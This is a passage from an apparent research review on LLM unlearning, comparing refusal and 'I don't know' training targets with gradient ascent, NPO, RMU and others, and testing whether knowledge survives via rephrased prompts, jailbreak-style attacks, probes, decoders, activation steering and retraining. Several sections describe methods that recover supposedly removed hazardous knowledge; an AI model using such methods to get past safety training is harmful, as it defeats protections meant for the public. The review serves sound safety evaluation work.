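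Part of the drop in accuracy on the retain set came from contradictions in the training data. For example, one false passage may say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in London. Nearly half of the pairs of false passages produced gradients that pointed in opposing directions. The researchers then wrote a consistent false biography for each person and generated new passages from it. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.6%, compared with 48.8% for the inconsistent passages, and accuracy on the retain set stayed at about 57%. A mixture with 90% consistent passages didn't produce this improvement. Making the passages consistent takes work that an "I don't know" target doesn't require, and the researchers didn't test whether consistency reduces hallucination.

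### Professing ignorance while reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, so researchers designing a target text must also decide how to treat the reasoning. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added reasoning to TOFU's questions and trained an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with three kinds of target. The direct target replaces both the reasoning and the answer with "I don't know". The answer-only target replaces just the answer and leaves the reasoning out of the loss. The reasoned target contains plausible reasoning about the question that becomes uncertain and ends without an answer.

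The table gives scores for forgetting 1% of the authors, followed by the average of the three scores at each forget-set size:

| Target | Utility | Forgetting in the answer | Forgetting in the reasoning | Average: 1%, 5%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.39 |
| Answer only | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.56, 0.47, 0.33 |
| Reasoned | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60, 0.48, 0.40 |

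The answer-only model answered "I don't know" after its reasoning had gone through the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, so anyone who could read the reasoning could still get them. The reasoned target had the best average at every size, but it reduced utility somewhat, and its lead almost disappeared on the larger forget sets. With 10% of the authors to forget, gradient ascent on the reasoning alone did better, averaging 0.45.

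Forgotten answers could also come back when the researchers made the models skip or shorten their reasoning. After four passes over the data, the model with direct targets seemed to have forgotten everything when it replied normally, but its replies without reasoning still overlapped heavily with the right answers. This is probably because training had tied "I don't know" to the start of the reasoning, which the model never reached when it skipped that step.

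### Do "I don't know" and "I can't help" share machinery?

Evidence about safety refusals should also apply to "I don't know" replies if both depend on the same internal process. To test whether they do, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In each set, one prompt asks about something that doesn't exist, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another makes a similar request about a real and sensitive target. A model should refuse both and answer the other two prompts, which are close variants.

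They studied three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and versions they had trained on both kinds of refusal. For each kind, they computed a refusal direction from the matched prompts. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most similar, which is a large overlap.

The paper also reports that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between the two. That sounds stronger, but it is the same result in another form. For two directions of length 1 with cosine *c*, the shared component is always

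$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

which is 0.94 for a cosine of 0.75, and leaves a separate component of 0.35.

A probe trained to separate unsafe requests from their safe variants also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy, about as well as it did on safety itself. A probe trained on unanswerable questions reached only 58% to 63% on unsafe requests, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues infer from this asymmetry that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. The second probe may also have learned partly to spot made-up names, which would help with questions about fictional people but not with unsafe requests.

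The two kinds of refusal separated most clearly in the last few layers. There, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the directions separated words about what is currently available from words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues describe this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the grounds later. Adding either direction to the activations made the models refuse more of the answerable prompts. The effect was strong in Llama but only slight in Gemma.

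This fits the results for IDK+AP, in which a target text about ignorance or inability produced refusals without removing knowledge. But the unanswerable questions in this study were about things that don't exist, so the models had no answer to give. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" when asked for the WHO's founding year still has the answer, and Son and colleagues did not test whether the same mechanism makes it decline.

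## What rephrased questions and jailbreak tests reveal

A model trained to answer "I can't say" when asked what year the WHO was founded may still give the year in a quiz or a fill-in-the-blank sentence. If it writes "1948" and the new wording didn't supply the year, the knowledge was still in its weights. A failure to answer is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because another wording might have worked.

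Even a right answer needs checking. A model that guesses gets a quarter of four-option questions right, and it can sometimes work out an answer from other facts it has kept. The best check is a comparison model that never learned the facts. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses one to calculate how much access to the facts remains:

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

Here $p_{FT}$ is the model's score before unlearning, $p_U$ is its score afterwards, and $p_O$ is the comparison model's score. If these are 80%, 35% and 20%, then *R* is 0.25, so the model keeps a quarter of the advantage it gained from learning the facts.

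### Testing a refusal and testing for a fact

A jailbreak test of safety training measures whether the model still refuses. If the model answers a dangerous request with confident but false instructions, it fails this test, even though it revealed no dangerous knowledge. A test of unlearning compares the reply with the correct answer, so the model would pass with the same false instructions or with gibberish.

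The jailbreak rates that Kim and Kim reported for different refusal formats therefore show how dependable the refusals were, but they don't show which format removed more knowledge. Qi and colleagues' tests with harmful openings have the same limit. "I don't know" training needs both rephrased questions and jailbreak tests, because it uses a refusal as the target text but aims to remove a fact.

### One fact in four formats

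Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested whether forgetting carries over from one question format to another. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct unlearn facts about 200 famous people and measured the probability each model assigned to the right answer. The formats were ordinary questions, questions about the same facts that the model had to answer one character at a time, sentences with a blank, and multiple-choice questions about the same facts as the blanks.

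Gradient ascent and NPO used passages about each person as training data. The other two methods used questions paired with refusals, training with either cross-entropy or DPO. The table shows how far the probability of the right answer fell, as a share of its original value. In each cell, the first figure is for facts the model should forget and the second for facts it should keep.

| Model | Method | Ordinary question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
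|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gradient ascent | 42%, 8% | 49%, 21% | 20%, 8% | 15%, 4% |
| | NPO | 47%, 6% | 53%, 21% | 20%, 7% | 17%, 5% |
| | Refusals, cross-entropy | 58%, 48% | 34%, 29% | 6%, 5% | 19%, 14% |
| | Refusals, DPO | 49%, 33% | 27%, 20% | 4%, 1% | 12%, 6% |
| Mistral | Gradient ascent | 42%, 16% | 41%, 16% | 3%, 1% | 55%, 42% |
| | NPO | 53%, 27% | 55%, 32% | 4%, 1% | 80%, 72% |
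| | Refusals, cross-entropy | 33%, 13% | 24%, 35% | 11%, 12% | rose 3%, rose 7% |
| | Refusals, DPO | 36%, 16% | 38%, 29% | 11%, 11% | 51%, 45% |

On Llama, cross-entropy training on refusals had the largest effect on ordinary questions, the format used in training, and almost none on multiple choice. It also reduced answers about other people nearly as much, so the model had mostly learned to decline questions in general. Gradient ascent and NPO were far more selective. On Mistral, the refusal methods lowered multiple-choice answers more than the other two did, but they affected the facts to keep equally, so the forgetting wasn't selective there either.

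The refusal methods used questions as training text and the other two methods used passages, so some of the difference in results may come from the format of the text rather than the training objective. Running gradient ascent on question-and-answer pairs would help to separate the two effects.

Training can make a word less likely without doing the same to the matching option letter, because the loss doesn't include the letter. Suppose a training passage says that Stephen King was born in 1947. Gradient ascent makes "1947" less likely after the words that come before it. In a multiple-choice question, "1947" is already printed next to option A, so the model only has to recognise it and write "A". If training had fully broken the model's internal link between King and 1947, "A" would have become less likely too. The 20% fall on Llama suggests that training weakened the link without breaking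 it.

Guessing makes the gap between formats look larger than it is. A model that knew nothing would still give the right letter a probability of about 25%, so Llama's starting figure of 71% could fall by at most 65% of its value. Gradient ascent achieved 31% of that possible drop and cross-entropy training on refusals achieved 9%, still well below the 49% and 34% they achieved on the blanks.

Ye, Zhang and Wu's own method edits one layer so that the model treats one person as another. After they redirected King to Donald Trump, Llama named *The Art of the Deal* as King's first novel. On Llama, this method produced the largest fall in every format and reduced performance on the facts to keep by at most 8%. But the probability of the right multiple-choice letter fell by only about a quarter.

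### Missing knowledge or a spoiled answer format

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) studied eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. The methods included RMU and gradient difference, but not NPO or training on refusals. The researchers gave the models WMDP biology questions that had been paraphrased, translated or otherwise reworded, or whose context had been changed, for example by adding unrelated text.

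An unlearning method called Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) left much of the knowledge in the models. An ELM version of Zephyr answered about 30% of the original questions correctly, but 57.3% when text containing no biology was added to the context. The correct answers must therefore have come from the model. Zephyr scored 66.5% before unlearning, so the added text restored 78% of its original advantage over the 25% expected by chance. Adding the text also raised the scores of ELM versions of Mistral and Llama to between 47% and 59%.

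RMU resisted the altered questions. Its Zephyr version scored 31% on the original questions and never more than 34% on the altered ones. Two other methods, PB&J and representation rerouting, were also resistant, without much loss of general ability. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), gradient difference and two more methods were resistant too, but those models did worse on a general-knowledge test, so some of their resistance may come from damage to their general ability. That test has only 100 questions, which makes small differences unreliable.

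Low accuracy can also mean that the model has stopped answering in the required format. When the researchers marked every reply other than A, B, C or D as wrong, RMU's accuracy was 14%, well below chance. Only 37% of its replies were one of those letters. The researchers therefore also checked which of the four letters had the highest score inside the model and counted that letter as its answer, whatever it had written.

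This method gave 39% accuracy on questions where RMU had replied with a valid letter and 25%, the same as guessing, on the rest. The letter scores therefore didn't uncover answers missing from the invalid replies. RMU probably disrupted some questions more than others. About 90% of ELM's replies to the original questions had the right format, yet its accuracy was also about 30%, so formatting can't explain ELM's low score.

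### Refusals, gradient ascent and NPO side by side

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, compared these methods on models that accept both text and pictures. They chose 250 well-known people, places, works and other subjects, and trained Qwen3-VL-8B to forget facts about them using text alone. They then tested the model with direct questions, paraphrases, questions that needed two steps of reasoning, and questions with a picture in place of the name. Accuracy was:

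| Method | Direct | Paraphrase | Two steps | Picture | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1% | 82.0% | 69.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 59.5% | 56.8% | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| NPO | 49.8% | 55.6% | 53.1% | 71.0% | 67.4% |
| Refusals, cross-entropy | 52.9% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 72.6% | 70.1% |

The paraphrases covered the same facts as the direct questions and were slightly harder before unlearning. After NPO, the model scored 5.8 points higher on the paraphrases than on the direct questions. So the model missed at least 5.8% of the facts when asked directly but got them right after a simple rewording, though a few of these correct answers could be lucky guesses.

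Forgetting carried over to new questions to almost the same extent with all three methods. Accuracy fell about three quarters as much on paraphrases as on direct questions, and about 30% as much with pictures. In the 2025 results, by contrast, refusals carried over worse than suppression on Llama. This may be because all the questions here call for an answer in words, which a model can easily replace with "I don't know". The refusal methods had done worst on multiple choice, which this experiment didn't include.

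The 2026 study of false answers by Ye and colleagues also tested the three methods, on two text-only models. The table sets its results beside those of Liu, Chen and colleagues:

| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy left on facts to forget | 50–55% | 35–52% | 26–45% |
| Points lost on facts to keep | 12–19 | 13–19 | 18–25 |
| Most forgetting | NPO | NPO | Gradient ascent |
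| Least loss on facts to keep | Refusals | Gradient ascent | NPO |

All three methods left a good deal of knowledge accessible to ordinary questions and damaged other knowledge, and none was consistently best. In the study of false answers, the refusal methods did most of their damage in the question-and-answer format, as in the 2025 benchmark. The two studies share authors and use the same set of 200 people, so they aren't fully independent.

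Forgetting can also be limited to the exact questions used in training. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote two sets of questions about the same scientific claims and applied unlearning to one set. After unlearning with gradient difference, OLMo-3-7B's accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on the trained questions but only from 89% to 88% on the others.

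Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* that gradient ascent and NPO both cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on direct questions by 72%, but cut it by only 33% and 31% on more complicated questions that the model could answer by ruling out alternatives. However, such questions can give away part of the answer, so a model that never knew the fact might also do fairly well on them.

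The choice of objective again seems to make little difference to how forgetting carries over between languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports broadly similar patterns for gradient ascent, NPO and DPO, with forgetting often carrying over better between languages that share a family or script. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* examined 70 unlearned models for each of three methods. Every model unlearned with RMU or SimNPO scored above the comparison model in at least one other language, as did 58 of the 70 unlearned with gradient difference. Some of the highest scores may be due to chance, since there were up to 174 languages to search.

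### What an attack success rate counts

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), stronger prompts seem to recover nearly everything a model was made to forget. The researchers used NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO to make a small Llama model forget two of TOFU's invented authors. An automated system then rewrote 40 questions about those authors in several ways and tried again when an attempt failed. It succeeded in 73% to 84% of cases, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. SimNPO scored an almost perfect 0.999 on forget quality, the standard statistical measure, yet the system succeeded in 75% of cases.

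These rates probably overstate how much knowledge survived. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for leaked information, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but false answer as a leak. This error is especially likely with NPO, which tends to produce fluent answers with invented details.

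In the paper's main example, the model correctly said after SimNPO that the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model never trained on him could guess this from his name. The researchers ran the same test on the original model but not on one never trained on the invented authors, so the results don't show how many of the successes were guesses.

Plain translations of the questions into seven languages gave a leak rate of only 2.95%, but the researchers measured leaks by how much the wording of the replies overlapped with reference answers. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. A correct answer in Arabic would share almost no words with an English reference, so unless the researchers translated the replies before scoring them, the zeros may result more from the measure than from the model's behavior.

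### Lost knowledge or a damaged model

A model that fails every question about a forgotten topic may have lost the facts or the ability to answer. The retain set, which tests facts the model should keep, helps to distinguish the two if it uses the same question format. After NPO, the probability Mistral assigned to the right spelled-out answer fell by 80% for facts to forget and by 72% for facts to keep, so most of the fall was general damage.

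A good retain score doesn't rule out damage elsewhere. Paul and colleagues trained a Llama model with NPO and a retain loss to forget medical claims. Its accuracy fell from 72% to 27% on the trained questions and from 56% to 15% on other questions about the same claims, so the forgetting seemed to have carried over to questions it wasn't trained on. Both retain scores rose, probably because the retain loss had trained the model on those questions. But the model's MMLU score fell from 65% to 47%. Researchers therefore need some test questions that are unrelated to both the forget set and the retain set.

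In Qian and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a method called PALU resisted recovery attempts better than the other five methods, but it also halved the model's score on a reasoning benchmark.

An "I don't know" answer is ambiguous for the same reason. When *Leak@k* (2025) added that option to the WMDP biology questions, the NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for RMU and 12.4% for the original model. The NPO model also often wrote gibberish. That and the irrelevant option Gu and colleagues used as a control are reasons not to treat such choices as admissions of ignorance.

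After training on refusals, a low retain score may mean the model is declining questions it could still answer. In the 2025 comparison of formats, the refusal methods hardly changed scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which are multiple-choice, but clearly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answer. If the training had erased general knowledge, the multiple-choice scores should have fallen too.

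## What probes find inside models trained not to answer

A model that fails every question about a topic may still compute the answers in one of its middle layers. Researchers look for these answers with probes, which read the activations directly and so don't depend on the model replying in the right format. But a carelessly designed probe can overestimate the model's knowledge by supplying information the model lacks.

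### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model stores the founding years of organisations. They run it on questions about many organisations and record the activations *h* in one layer at the end of each question. They then train a probe to predict the year from *h*, while the larger model stays frozen. The simplest kind is linear. To tell whether an organisation dates from after 1950, it computes

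$$p(\text{after 1950} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where σ is the logistic function and training adjusts only *w* and *b*. The researchers test the probe on other organisations and repeat the process for every layer.

The probe must be tested on organisations that were absent from its training data. A question about the WHO contains its name, so the activations will reflect that name regardless of what information the model has stored about the organisation. If the WHO was in the probe's training data, the probe could learn to output "1948" whenever it detects the name. Memorising such pairs is easy with a few hundred examples and thousands of numbers in each activation.

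A control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Researchers assign each organisation a random year, train the probe on some questions about it and test it on others. The model has no information about these years, so any success comes from the probe. If a probe scores 80% on the real years and 75% on the random ones, the model has contributed little. As another control, researchers can run the same probe on a model that was never trained on the facts to see how many answers are guessable.

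Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. A probe could probably detect whether a question is in capital letters, although this rarely affects the answer. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations or weights and see whether the output changes, so a probe alone can't explain why the model stopped answering. Unused knowledge is still a problem for unlearning, since anyone with the weights could train a similar probe.

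### The wrapper hypothesis

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, proposed that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities intact and adds a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. They tested this on small models with precisely defined abilities.

One model learned to count how often a given letter, almost always *a*, appeared in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that often or always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get the right answer for such strings by counting *a* as before and adding one.

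The model seems to have kept its ability to count *a*. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made it count *a* well again and count *b* worse. Linear probes could still read the number of *a*s from its activations. Retraining it to count *a* took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had first learned to count *b*.

This task made a wrapper likely because the old ability helped with the new one. A model can write "I can't help with that", however, without working out the dangerous answer. The researchers' second experiment is closer to safety training. They trained small language models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them in three ways to stop writing twists. At the lower learning rate, probes showed that none of the three methods had removed much information about twists.

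The most useful comparison is with a model that had never trained on twists. After the most effective fine-tuning, an automatic classifier found twists in 12% of a model's stories, the same share as for the never-trained model. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the share was 44% or 56% for the fine-tuned model, depending on the learning rate used in fine-tuning, and 31% for the never-trained model. The two models therefore differed internally, even though they had produced twists at the same rate before those 30 steps.

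In 2024, Jain and colleagues applied this approach to safety training, using the artificial language in which models learned to return an empty token for unsafe inputs. They subtracted a feed-forward layer's weights before safety training from its weights afterward to get the change, Δ*W*. This change strongly affected unsafe inputs but had almost no effect on safe ones. After training, one direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variance in the activations for unsafe inputs, compared with 12% for safe inputs. This fits the evidence for a single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues published the same year.

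They also tested whether this change caused the behaviour, by scaling it:

$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

Raising α from 0 to 1 separated safe and unsafe inputs more clearly. Raising it above 1 made the model with ordinary supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. This is better evidence that the model uses the change than a probe could give.

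The study compared supervised training, DPO, and an unlearning method that combined cross-entropy on the empty token with gradient ascent on the unsafe answer. DPO and unlearning separated the inputs more than supervised training did. The desired reply was the same empty token under all three objectives, so its wording can't have caused the difference.

### Decoding answers from every layer

Later work looked for specific facts in larger models. For each layer of an unlearned model, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trains a copy of the model's output stage to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations. It trains these decoders on 80% of the forget set, computing the loss only on the answer tokens, and tests them on the other 20%.

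The researchers used three benchmarks. On TOFU, a small Llama model had to forget 400 questions and answers about 20 invented authors. On MUSE-News, Llama-2-7B had to forget news articles, and the researchers tested whether it could continue the articles word for word and whether it knew their contents. On WMDP, Zephyr-7B had to forget hazardous biology, and the researchers rewrote the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones.

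The table shows how much the models still revealed in their ordinary output on TOFU and MUSE-News. The TOFU scores measure whether an answer implies the correct one, and the MUSE-News scores measure overlap in wording. PARS is the paper's own method.

| Method | TOFU, one answer | TOFU, 64 sampled answers | MUSE-News, word for word | MUSE-News, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 26.7 | 84.3 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
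| Gradient difference | 22.4 | 80.5 | 22.5 | 53.4 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 0.3 | 41.3 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 13.9 | 47.1 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | – | – |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 0.9 | 40.1 |

The decoders generally recovered more from the hidden layers than the models gave in their output. On TOFU, this was true of almost every method. On MUSE-News, the decoders recovered a significant amount of the articles' wording from several layers, even for models that had almost stopped reproducing it. They also recovered more facts from the final layers than appeared in the output. On WMDP, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO left almost no hazardous knowledge in the output, but the decoders still recovered a substantial amount.

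RMU's results on WMDP show why the type of probe matters. RMU reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, and earlier linear probes found little knowledge in the model's hidden layers. But with free-form decoding, the model leaked substantially more than its multiple-choice results suggested. A multiple-choice probe only ranks four options at one position in the text, so training can defeat it by disrupting that ranking, whereas a decoder that writes a whole answer can draw on information from many positions.

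But a decoder that can write whole answers can also memorise more. The output stage of the Llama model used for TOFU has about 260 million weights, and the decoder had only about 320 questions to learn from. Each author has 20 questions, so a random split would put about 16 in training and 4 in the test. If the decoder learns from a training question that an author writes historical fiction, it could use this to answer a test question about the author's style. The researchers neither ran a control task nor tested the decoder on a model that had never learned the facts, so it's unclear how much of the recovered information came from the unlearned models.

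The problem appears in one of the paper's examples, a MUSE-News question about the year in which Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO, the model answered "2004", but a decoder at layer 28 gave the right year, 2005. A model that had never seen the article might also have guessed 2005, because the couple's civil partnership in December of that year was widely reported.

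PARS tries to remove whatever the decoders can find. It trains decoders on several layers at the same time as the model and penalises the model when they succeed:

$$\min_\theta\; L_f(\theta) + \alpha L_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,L_p\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

Here $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the forget and retain losses, $L_p(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$ is the total loss of the best decoders $\phi^*$, and $|L_p|$ is the number of layers they read. Because of the minus sign, the model's loss falls as the decoders' loss rises. The paper's introduction describes "perfect" forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in leakage over 64 samples, but its results table shows much smaller gains over NPO, from 18.6 to 13.0 and from 75.9 to 73.7. The decoders read only four layers in each model, and information could survive in a form they can't read.

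### Measuring knowledge without training a probe

A trained probe can learn the facts itself, and one way to avoid this is to compare activations without training a probe. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's activations for a question about Harry Potter with its activations for the same question about an invented "Alex Ryden". Subtracting one from the other should cancel the effect of the wording and leave what the model associates with the name.

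If the model knows the subject, these differences should point in similar directions across many questions. If it doesn't, they should scatter, which the paper calls activation fragmentation. One measure divides the questions into *B* batches, finds the average direction $\hat d_b$ for each batch and computes the average squared distance between them:

$$\text{scatter} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{b\ne b'}\big\|\hat d_b - \hat d_{b'}\big\|^2$$

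The squared distance between two directions of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so it is 0 if they are identical, 0.4 if their cosine is 0.8, and 2 if they are perpendicular.

In all ten models tested, questions about Harry Potter produced less scattered directions than questions about TOFU's invented authors. The difference may not be due to knowledge, because the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, while the 100 TOFU questions were a random sample covering many authors. Names of unrelated people could produce scattered directions even if the model knew all of them well. A fairer comparison would use many questions about one unknown author.

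Peleg and colleagues then made three models forget Harry Potter, *Star Wars* and Shakespeare. Averaging their results over these subjects gives the following scatter scores:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| DPO | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.69 (two subjects) |

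NPO and DPO hardly changed the average scatter. Gradient ascent had a large but inconsistent effect on the geometry, increasing scatter on the Llama models and reducing it on Qwen. The models trained with gradient ascent also produced almost no correct words in the recovery tests, which may reflect general damage as much as forgetting. For most subjects, the Llama results show the opposite of the claim in the paper's discussion that gradient ascent leaves a concept's geometry largely intact while RMU shifts it more noticeably.

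It's also unclear how well scatter predicts whether someone could recover the knowledge. More scatter went with less recovery when the models first saw several example answers (a correlation of −0.51). Recovery with optimised text in the prompt barely correlated with scatter, though it did correlate with other measures of the activations. The optimised-text test also has a basic problem, because the unmodified models scored zero on every subject even though they knew the subjects, while some unlearned models scored 100%. Each score was based on only five questions.

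### Why the change appears in late layers

To find out which parts of a model stop it from answering, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, put parts of the original model back into an unlearned one. They relied on an account of feed-forward layers as a kind of memory, in which a layer's output is

$$M = m\,W_V$$

Each row of $W_V$ is a value vector that makes certain tokens more likely, and the coefficients *m* set how strongly each vector contributes. If one vector makes "1948" more likely and training reduces its coefficient from 5 to 0, the date can disappear from the output even though the vector hasn't changed.

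The researchers used DPO and gradient difference to make Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B forget well-known subjects. They then restored one kind of component at a time, usually in five neighbouring layers, and measured how far the model's token scores returned to their original values:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{error after restoration}}{\text{error before restoration}}$$

The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's scores. For example, if restoration reduces the error from 10 to 2, recovery is 0.8.

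| What the researchers restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle and late layers | Above 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

Training seems to have changed the coefficients that weight the model's value vectors much more than the vectors themselves. But the high scores don't prove that the unlearned model could still find the answer, because the restored coefficients came from the original model answering the same question and could have contained information about the answer.

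*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* avoids most of this problem. In its main experiments, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B were first taught about the authors described in the TOFU dataset, then trained with DPO to prefer "I don't know" to the right answers about two of them. The early and middle layers, where the models represent meaning in a form shared across languages, stayed largely intact. The late layers, which turn that meaning into words in a particular language, changed more.

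The researchers then worked out how unlearning had shifted the activations and used a single direction to reverse the shift. This restored 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. One direction can't contain the answers to dozens of questions, so most of the answers must have come from the unlearned model's own weights. This is strong evidence that the training suppressed knowledge without removing it. Finding the direction required the model from before unlearning, which an outsider might not have.

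A change in late layers doesn't mean the facts are stored there. In *Behemoth* (2026), a study of models trained on synthetic facts, activation patching identified the early and middle layers, along with the last layer at the end of the prompt, as the most important for recalling a fact. Yet fine-tuning only the final blocks changed facts just as accurately and did less damage to other facts. Fine-tuning may alter late layers simply because that is an easy way to change the output.

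Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turn patching around. They insert the unlearned model's activations into the original model, one layer at a time, and check whether the original can still produce the answer. They also do this with activations from a model that never trained on the forget set. The score for a layer is

$$\text{erasure} = \frac{\text{fall in log-probability with the unlearned model's activations}}{\text{fall with the never-trained model's activations}}$$

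limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose the never-trained model's activations lower the log-probability of the right answer by 2 and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.5. The erasure score is 0.25, so most of the knowledge is still usable at that layer. The overall score averages the layers where the never-trained model makes a clear difference, giving more weight to those where the difference is larger.

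As a check, the researchers applied the measure to 1-billion-parameter Llama models trained without some or all of the forget set. A model trained without half of it scored 0.496, and one trained without any of it scored 1. The measure also distinguished models trained on the forget set from those trained without it, with an AUC of 0.971, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CKA, a common measure of how similar two models' activations are, reached only 0.648.

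This test trains no decoder, so its results can't reflect facts that a decoder learned in training. But it can miss information that unlearning has rearranged in the activations, because the original model may be unable to read it even though a newly trained decoder could.

### Wrong answers and uncertainty

Replacing an answer is different from removing it. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, a 2025 EMNLP paper by Sun, Manakul and colleagues, uses the term obfuscation for methods that hide knowledge by adding false or irrelevant information. Suppose a model has learned to say, falsely, that the WHO dates from 1962. Given four years to choose from, it might assign 94% to 1962 and 2% to each of the others. Its entropy is then 0.29, compared with 1.39 if it assigned 25% to each year. Low entropy shows that the model has learned a new answer, whether or not it still stores the old one.

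The paper's remedy is to generate multiple-choice questions about the target and train the model to spread its probability evenly over the options. This avoids teaching it a new falsehood, but a model that had never learned the WHO's founding year might still give 1948 a higher probability than 1848, because it had learned roughly when other international organisations began. Because the training target applies to the output, a model could also learn to produce even probabilities without losing the fact.

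### Evidence on the wording of the target

The multilingual steering experiment gives good evidence that much of the knowledge survives "I don't know" training. Free-form decoding suggests the same for gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, but this evidence is less conclusive because of the missing controls. RMU may also leave more readable knowledge than multiple-choice tests suggest. The evidence about plain gradient ascent is harder to interpret because this method can damage the whole model. The experiments on safety refusals mostly concern how a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and provide little evidence about what it knows about the hazards.

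None of these studies of stored knowledge changes only the wording of the target text. The studies that use DPO can't be grouped together either, because the preferred replies in the multilingual study are claims not to know the answer, while Peleg and colleagues use correct answers to unrelated questions. A difference between their results could come from the replies, the models or the facts.

Two experiments described earlier vary the wording and look inside the model, but neither measures knowledge. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that probes could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts equally well after training on fixed refusals and on request-specific responses. Labunets found that more varied first words made refusals less dependent on one direction. Researchers could test the effect on knowledge directly by training copies of one model on the same questions, each with a different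 type of response (fixed refusals, varied refusals, explanations or "I don't know"), until all the copies declined equally often. They could then use the same probe on each copy and on a model that had never learned the answers.

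## What retraining brings back

Brief retraining can recover facts that prompts and probes miss. A relearning test is most reliable when the retraining data contains no clues to the answers, for example when retraining a model on other organisations' founding years makes it give the WHO's founding year again.

### Telling recovery from new learning

Suppose a model has unlearned the founding years of 100 organisations. Researchers retrain it on 80 of them and test it on the other 20, with four years to choose from each time. The results might look like this:

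| Model | Right answers before retraining | Right answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, but the years are still in the weights | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Unlearned, and the years are gone | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Never learned the years | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Before retraining, nobody could tell the three models apart. After retraining on 80 of the years, the first model gets 16 of the other 20 right, which would happen by guessing about once in 2.6 million attempts. The 80 years give no clue to the other 20, so the answers must have come from the weights.

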